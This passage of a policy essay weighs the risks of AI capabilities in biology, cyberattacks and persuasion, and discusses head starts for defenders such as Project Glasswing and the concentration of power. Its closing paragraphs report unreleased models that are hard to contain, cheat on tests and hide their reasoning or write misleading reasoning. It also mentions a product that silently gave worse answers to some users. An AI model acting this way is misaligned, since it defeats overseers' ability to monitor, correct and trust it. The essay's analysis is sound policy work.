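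So few people finished that the team later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that language models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a slightly lower chance of success, no effect or more than double the chance, though the team put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the main comparison.

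Despite this null result, the models may have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. The team designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is still useful evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold improvement on a typical task, for novices using the models of mid-2025. It also shows that written tests can be misleading. The models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case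 estimate, because people are getting better at using models and newer systems make fewer errors. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

A finding of "no significant difference" is a poor reason to dismiss a catastrophic risk, because even a modest improvement could matter if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the 1.42-fold improvement carried over fully to the chance of an attack, it would add 4,200 expected deaths a year. The upper end of the interval would add 16,200, and the lower end would subtract 2,600. We can't tell from the trial whether the improvement would carry over, because the trial left out getting materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into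 one project.

Developers treat their 2026 models as considerably more dangerous. Anthropic, for example, places Claude Mythos 5.1 at its CB-1 threshold for known weapons, though partly as a precaution. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that leading models far surpass experts with doctorates, who answered 38% of its biology questions correctly. It adds that knowledge alone is not equivalent to an experienced researcher's support in the laboratory, although models have become considerably better at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems.

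None of this evidence measures the same thing as the trial, which had a control group. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise relied on participants' own opinions of how much the model had helped, and the trial gives a reason to distrust such opinions. Over the weeks of the trial, participants who used the internet without a model became more convinced that language models would have helped them, while those who had models became less convinced. But the 2026 models are a year newer than those in the trial, so decision-makers can't rely on the trial to show that they are safe. For a hosted model, it seems reasonable to keep the biology filters while someone repeats the trial with current models and more participants. The same uncertainty is a stronger reason to wait before releasing open weights.

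### Cyber attack: simulated networks

It is easier to test whether a model can attack a computer network, because the whole test can take place on computers. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out a complete attack. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates an attacker who already has access to a company's network and lets a model do the rest. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to explore it, steal passwords, move from one computer to another and finally take data from a protected database. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps, up from 14 hours in the abstract of its first report on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

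Each attempt in the table below could use up to 100 million tokens. The figures come from three AISI publications, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from an assessment AISI made with its American counterpart, CAISI (2026).

| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete attacks |
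|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Money can replace some of the attacker's skill. The first report found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the person in charge needed no technical knowledge. A 100-million-token attempt cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

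The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that its designers planted. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 runs out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

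These are results about an AI capability, and the marginal risk could be much smaller or larger. The tests had several features that made the attack easier:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack.
- An error in the setup let the models reach internal systems at the start, though without any passwords.
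- AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget or a skilled human partner might produce better results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

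Detection may be the defence that matters most. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% at simulated network attacks but only 52% at evasion, almost the same as its predecessor. It also failed against fully hardened targets. Earlier in 2026, *AgentCyberRange* found that the models it tested left warning signals when they faced defences, and that their results varied a lot between runs. An organisation that monitors its network closely therefore still has a reasonable chance of stopping such an attack, while one that does no monitoring may not notice it.

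To estimate marginal risk from these results, we need to know what attackers could already use. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July 2026. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests by AISI and CAISI. An attacker with a one-in-ten success rate can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and nobody reacts to the failures, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that complete attacks on weakly defended networks are no longer confined to a few closed models.

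Because Kimi K3 is already available, another model that can attack weak networks adds less risk than Mythos Preview would have added in April. An open model that could solve Zero Energy would add much more, because Kimi K3 failed to finish even the easier range in nine of its ten attempts. The same release could therefore add little risk for a neglected network and a great deal for a well-protected one.

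The comparison also goes out of date quickly. AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. It does not know whether open models will keep up with the latest advances. A decision-maker who restricts a capability because no open model has it should plan to review that decision within a few months.

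### Persuasion: when misuse looks like ordinary use

A request to persuade people is harder to judge than a request to attack a network, because a charity, a political campaign and a fraudster may all ask for the same thing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on a British political issue from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again.

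AI models changed people's opinions more than every group of humans did, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. An additional eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

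AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasiveness closely followed the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were true. People could barely tell when their partner gave them false information.

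In a further experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. This may help more children when the charity is real, but a fraudster could use the same technique to steal money through a fake charity. A filter that reads the conversation can't distinguish the two uses unless it can check who receives the money.

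The six steps are still useful here, but the second becomes the hardest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the harm depends on what AI persuasion replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a model that gives accurate facts could leave voters better informed, which would make the marginal risk negative. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. A developer could reduce the risk by improving accuracy without restricting access, though a campaign could still choose only the facts that suit it.

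The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the shift in political opinion from AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and researchers detected no effect on new donations after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. The number of conversations may be a larger danger, as with the extra attempts on hospitals, because AI removes the need to hire someone to write every message. People must still be willing to spend time on these conversations, and the median political conversation in the experiments took 14 minutes.

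Since the content looks the same, restrictions should focus on observable conduct, such as running thousands of accounts under false names or collecting money for a charity that doesn't exist. A provider could also limit the length and speed of replies, as the researchers did, but this would make the model worse for everyone who wants a thorough answer. Refusing all persuasive writing would be worse still, because it would burden ordinary political expression, and determined fraudsters could turn to an open model.

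### Small increases that add up

A rule that limits only marginal risk has a serious weakness, because each release becomes one of the existing tools against which developers compare the next one. Suppose every new model adds 10% to the existing risk and everyone agrees that 10% is acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every developer followed the rule and nobody decided that the total increase was acceptable. Competing developers can produce this result in good faith, since each can truthfully say that its own model is only slightly more dangerous than its rival's.

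The decision-maker can also set a fixed ceiling on the total risk. Suppose the original risk is 100 on some scale and the ceiling is 150. Four releases that each add 10% bring the risk to 146, and a fifth would bring it to 161, so the ceiling rules it out even though it passes the relative test. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows this because risk can be compared with situations other than the present one. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological threats is one example, but someone still has to decide how much added risk is too much.

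A ceiling is difficult to apply because nobody can measure total risk precisely enough. Even the individual increases are too small to detect. By the standard formula, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 23,000 people in each group to detect a 10% rise in the share of novices who complete the core tasks, from 6.6% to about 7.3%. The trial by Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each group. A developer would therefore have to define the ceiling as a task that the model must not enable, such as a novice completing the whole sequence without expert help, and leave a margin for error.

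The ceiling can also be unfair or pointless. If four developers use up the allowance, a fifth can't release its model, even if that model is no more dangerous than theirs. And if one developer ignores the limit and publishes weights above it, a strict ceiling would still block other developers from releasing models that add nothing to the danger, so people would lose the benefits of those models without being any safer.

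For these reasons, it makes sense to use both tests. When total risk is below the ceiling, the decision-maker can weigh the marginal risk of a release against its benefits. Above the ceiling, a release should go ahead only if there is good evidence that it adds practically no risk, and "only 10% more" would not qualify. This rule does not bring total risk back down after someone else has exceeded the ceiling. That would take better defences, such as closer monitoring of networks or stricter screening of DNA orders. The ceiling is useful partly because it shows when those defences have become urgent.

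## Whether attackers or defenders gain more, and for how long

The harm from releasing a new AI capability depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. It also depends on who gets the capability first, because defences such as closer monitoring of networks and stricter screening of DNA orders take time to set up. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for roughly how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

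### When both sides get better

Giving everyone the same flaw-finding model can change the balance between attackers and defenders, even though both improve. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple mathematical models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to study what happens when both sides invest more. In both models, the added investment favoured attackers when investment was low and defenders when it was high, a pattern they call OD-scaling.

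A small example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't repaired it. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). The last column of the table is for the case where the defender repairs only 12% of the flaws it finds.

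| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 100% | 0 | 88 |

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an independent chance *p* of finding any one of them. If defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find, the expected number that attackers find and defenders leave unrepaired is 100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*). When defenders repair everything they find, better search tools for both sides help attackers until *p* reaches one half, and help defenders after that. When defenders can repair only half or less of what they find, better search tools for both sides always help attackers.

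An attacker may also need only one flaw. If both sides find 99% of the flaws and defenders fix all the ones they find, there is still about a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one that works.

The example assumes that the two sides search independently. In practice, two people using the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, so whoever searches first has an advantage. This is the main reason to give defenders a head start, a period when they have the capability and attackers don't.

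### Software and biology

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when published research helps attackers more than defenders. Two of the factors they identify are whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside science would discover the same thing anyway. They find that debates about publishing AI research borrowed ideas from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defence, and they argue against assuming the same is true of AI research.

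Both factors favour disclosing an ordinary software flaw. The software's maker can send one repair to millions of computers, and secrecy gives little protection because attackers may well find the flaw themselves.

The same two factors favor secrecy for some biological discoveries. Suppose a model identifies a change that would make a virus spread more easily. Publishing the change would let scientists start work on a vaccine, but they would have to develop, test and manufacture it, and then enough people would have to take it. Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would only have to make the virus. Secrecy also protects people much more than it does in software if few could have discovered the change without the model.

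A capability's field is only a rough guide, though. An AI system that detects outbreaks early mostly helps defenders, even though it is a biological capability. A flaw in a discontinued device that Forescout examined is more like the virus, because the device no longer has a vendor to repair it. It is more useful to ask who could repair the weakness and how long they would need.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

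In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if defence failed altogether. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that there is some level of technology at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated if the world stayed roughly as it is now, with limited ability to prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and at least a few people who would welcome the destruction.

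Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home. If one person in ten million wanted to use one, a population of eight billion would include 800 such people, and the police would have to stop every one of them. Bostrom concludes that stabilising this world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

The obvious objection to this remedy is that it requires great central power. An institution able to watch everyone closely enough to stop 800 unknown people could also find and silence its critics, and it might be impossible to remove. Bostrom is aware of this and presents the hypothesis as a new way to weigh the risks and benefits of mass surveillance and world government. He does not claim that our world is vulnerable.

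The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias. He has yet to see data supporting the common claim that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage, whether with guns, poison, germs, computer hacking or any of the other usual examples. He also worries that people make bad policy when they reason from very unlikely, extreme cases. These are good reasons not to restrict technology in general because of a thought experiment, but they are less persuasive against restricting a particular AI capability that testers have measured. A decision-maker needs to know only whether a single misuse of that capability could be catastrophic and whether anyone could stop it in time, not whether the hypothesis is true.

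### How an AI capability spreads

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get the same capability, which happens partly because computing becomes more efficient. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of greater efficiency: an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets better performance for the same money.

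An AI capability can spread to many more people while the leading companies stay ahead. For example, if a model with some dangerous capability costs $800 million to train and the cost halves every year, a developer with $400 million could train it after one year, one with $100 million after three, and one with $12.5 million after six. But after three years, the largest developer's $400 million would buy four times the training that the capability requires, so that developer may have found capabilities that nobody else has.

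Pilz, Heim and Brown's account implies that large developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else some warning. But the developers' better models won't necessarily protect anyone. A hospital with a flawed device is exposed once criminals can afford a model that finds the flaw, unless someone has already used a better model to find and fix it.

The delay is shortest for models with open weights, because their developers can't control who uses them. In July 2026, AISI described the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Its overall estimate of the lag, four to seven months, combines two kinds of test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October figure for cybersecurity. In May, Epoch AI had measured the average lag since January on its index of general ability.

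| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

These figures are fairly close, given that the two organisations used different tests, but we can't tell from AISI's whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't reach the hardest levels of an exploit-development test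 based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser.

A head start can also be shorter than the open-weight lag, because attackers may steal a model, bypass its filters or use a competitor's. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Sixteen days later, on 23 April according to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed AISI's simulated attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. The defenders' head start then depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's restrictions.

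### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a head start with its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

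The model had already found flaws that people had missed for many years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to take complete control of a computer, starting from an ordinary user's account. Maintainers fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

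On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in a new version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier one. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results yet, because the industry by convention keeps a new flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner.

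Anthropic then widened the project in stages. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, announced the addition of the newer model to Anthropic's Claude Security product and a $35 million fund for open-source software. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the existing partners into one of the three tiers of its new access programme.

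More is publicly known about repairs to open-source software, because Anthropic has scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and tracks the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
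| Reported flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers then have to write a fix, which took about two weeks on average for the serious flaws Anthropic had reported by May. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive large numbers of worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

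Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that at this stage, the number of people who can make repairs matters more than how good the model is at finding flaws.

### What outside observers made of it

On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) notes that others suspected a marketing strategy. It also describes a memo in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, warned that attackers would gain disproportionately because organisations had not built their repair processes to handle so many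 flaws.

The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. It counts only 217 repairs among the 37,966 findings, about 0.6%. It traces 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, roughly 0.5% of the year's total, and finds that attackers have used only two of them.

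Garrity is right that repair has fallen far behind discovery, but the 0.6% figure exaggerates the gap. Most of the 37,966 findings are a model's unchecked guesses, so maintainers had no chance to repair them. The count of 217 comes from Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard gives 629. Garrity had already noted a gap between these two sources in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Between September and November, the ledger's total rose from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's rose from 421 to 629. Anthropic should explain the difference, because outsiders can't tell from these totals whether repairs had almost stopped or were continuing steadily.

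The low number of attacks is also hard to interpret. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, as Garrity suspects, or defenders may have fixed the dangerous ones in time.

There is better evidence that the project has moved work onto maintainers. In October, Anthropic launched a service that lets them request a scan and check the results themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six had low severity.

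That figure isn't directly comparable with the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic's dashboard lists as valid, because the 94.2% covers only findings that a security firm reviewed. Nearly two thirds of the reports sent to maintainers had not been reviewed this way. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't repair. A maintainer deciding whether to accept unreviewed reports should therefore expect a much lower share to be useful, although curl is only one project.

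### How much a head start can achieve

Suppose people repair half of the remaining flawed systems every two months. After *t* months, the share still flawed is (1/2)^(*t*/2), which is 25% after four months and about 9% after seven. Slower repairs would leave much larger shares flawed.

| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Still flawed after 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
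|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 50% |

If repairs are fast, extending the head start from four months to seven cuts the number of exposed systems by almost two thirds. The extra three months make little difference if repairs are slow, so money would then be better spent on speeding up repairs than on keeping the model secret for longer.

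Some systems can't be repaired because they have no vendor. If these make up 10% of all systems, and people repair the rest at the fast rate, 18% of all systems are still exposed after seven months. A longer head start helps the owners of systems without a vendor only if they use it to replace those systems or disconnect them from the internet.

A published repair protects only the people who install it, and may help attackers find the flaw in everyone else's systems. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a repair, so the 629 flaws it lists as patched may still be present on many computers. The decision-maker should measure how many systems run the repaired version.

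The organisations that take longest to install repairs are often those with the least money and staff. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew (*Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*) that repairs are especially difficult for critical infrastructure providers, and that it is still unclear how much people with fewer resources will benefit. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access in June.

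People who favour open-weight models think wider access helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face's. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a defence that works once can stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that criminals with ransomware can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is strongest when one repair protects everyone automatically, as with a browser that updates itself. Papadatos is more convincing about hospitals, where staff may have to test each update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

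### Preventing the spread or using the delay

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should keep dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors such as terrorists. The same year, the policy researcher Helen Toner argued for adapting to a capability in the time before it spreads. Both aims could justify restricting a new capability at first, but they would lead to different decisions a few months later, when the choice is between tightening the restrictions and helping more defenders prepare.

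Prevention is difficult to sustain if open models are only four to seven months behind. One developer can't extend that period by restricting its own models. Every other developer able to train such a model, including those in other countries, would have to accept similar limits, and their number keeps growing as computing gets cheaper. Enforcing the limits would eventually require the kind of central power that makes Bostrom's remedy worrying.

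Adaptation fails if the defence takes much longer to build than the capability takes to spread. Seven months is long enough to repair most flaws in software that has an active maintainer and updates automatically, but not to develop a new vaccine, produce it and vaccinate most of the world.

Toner's approach therefore seems better for most software flaws, and it gives a developer a reason to share a flaw-finding model with more defenders each month, even at some risk of leaks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's approach is better for the few biological capabilities that could kill millions of people before any defence was ready. Restricting these capabilities for only a year or two is still worthwhile, provided governments use the time to improve DNA order screening and speed up vaccine production.

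## How restriction and sharing shift power

While defenders have a head start, a few organisations can do something that nobody else can. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners so that they would repair software, and they did. But a model that finds unknown flaws in a company's own systems can also find them in a competitor's or a government's. Anyone who grants a head start is therefore giving the recipients power, and has to consider how they could use it other than as promised.

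### What counts as power concentration

Power concentration means that a few people or organisations gain the means to override everyone else's choices. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Authoritarian governments and monopolies already have a lot of power in this sense. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions:

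1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power.
2. They use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. Their position becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A company that sells the only good model for finding flaws may meet the first condition, but it doesn't meet the third if its customers can switch to a rival next year.

Stead and Hobbs describe several routes to extreme concentration. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

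| Route | How a few people could gain control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | AI replaces paid work and a few developers capture the income, or one country's economy far outgrows the rest | A developer dictates terms to industries that can't run without its model |
| Political | Coups, the gradual erosion of democracy, mass surveillance and targeted repression | A government uses a model to find its critics and denies them any comparable tool |
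| Military | Automated enforcement, or a lead large enough to neutralise other countries' defences | One state alone can disable its rivals' command networks |

One kind of power can help its holder gain another. Control over what people know and believe can strengthen other kinds of power, and a rich company can capture the body that regulates it.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, workers can strike, and senior officials can remove a leader. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken all of these checks by doing these people's work. A lead in AI could also reinforce itself, or a society could become so dependent on one system that it has no alternative.

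This definition is better suited to studying catastrophes than to deciding about access. A government that used AI to strip a tenth of its citizens of their rights wouldn't meet it, because it requires a majority. And a decision-maker who waited for power to become entrenched would be too late to prevent it. Access decisions mostly affect the first condition, so a decision-maker should act on that one and use the other two to judge how much is at stake.

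### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

A coup normally needs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or warn someone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. One of their routes starts from exclusive access, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer builds a model that surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer networks.
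2. A few senior people in the company or the government can use the model without restrictions, and nobody else can.
3. They run many copies at once, which gives them the output of a large staff without any staff who might object.
4. They use this output to gain more power, for instance by breaking into military networks or winning over key officials.
5. When they are strong enough, they seize control of the state.

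A safety rule can accidentally bring about the second step if it keeps the public from using a model but lets insiders use it without filters.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe two routes that depend on loyalty. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The leaders of an AI company could also build a secret loyalty into systems that pass security tests and later go into military use. Wide access does not protect against a secret loyalty, because if every ministry relies on the same provider's model, they would all be using a model with that loyalty. Publishing the weights would let more people look for it, although they might not find it.

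The argument concerns models much more capable than any that outsiders have measured. Even GPT-6 Astra was unreliable at evading detection in Irregular's evaluation, and that would seriously handicap a secret plot. The plotters would also need their exclusive access to last, but OpenAI released a comparable model about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If a plot takes a year to prepare and a rival company has an equally good model within two months, the government can use the rival's model to find the flaws the plotters were counting on. However, someone has to look for those flaws, and the rival company's leaders may not be trustworthy either.

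Given these doubts, an AI-enabled coup is unlikely with current models. But the doubts are a poor reason to postpone precautions, because the people with exclusive access to a model would be the first to know when it had become capable enough to help stage one.

### Safety rules that favour insiders

Power can shift to insiders even if nobody plots anything. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made this case against proposals to license the development of the most advanced models:

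1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm.
2. A regulator that insists on safe models must therefore stop people from using them directly, and allow only a narrow service such as a chatbot.
3. People with the full model can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of everyone who has only the service.
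4. Anyone who cares about money or power will then try to steal a model, train their own, or get a senior job at a company that has one or an agency that regulates it.
5. In the end only people with enormous resources, or with no scruples about theft, have the strongest technology.

Howard also warned that a licensing board would have the final say on who could build this technology and might become the most powerful group in the world.

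He claimed both that controls on models can't work and that they would concentrate power. Both can be true, because a control can fail to stop spies and rich companies while still stopping universities and small firms. Such a control would concentrate power without making society safer.

Howard estimated that a company or government could train a competitive model for about $100 million, which the world's 2,000 largest companies could easily afford. By 2026, the full cost of a new leading model had reached billions of dollars, according to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Fewer organisations can now afford to catch up, which supports Howard's worry about concentration but weakens his claim that controls are futile.

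Developers use their models in training and testing before release, and an unreleased model can harm outsiders during that use, as in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Another of his premises, that developing a model can't cause harm because a model does nothing until someone uses it, has therefore become harder to defend. He concluded from it that the law should regulate uses, but a rule that covered only public uses would not cover a breach like this one.

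Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, cites an Anthropic policy as an example of how providers can use their position. The policy allowed one of Anthropic's products to silently give worse answers to people who appeared to be using it to train competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but he objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. The secrecy was also a problem in itself, because users may never find out that they are getting subtly worse answers and so may not know to go elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

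### Models that only their developers use

The insiders' advantage is greatest when a developer keeps a model entirely to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

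According to these sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also makes it better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers used to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning.

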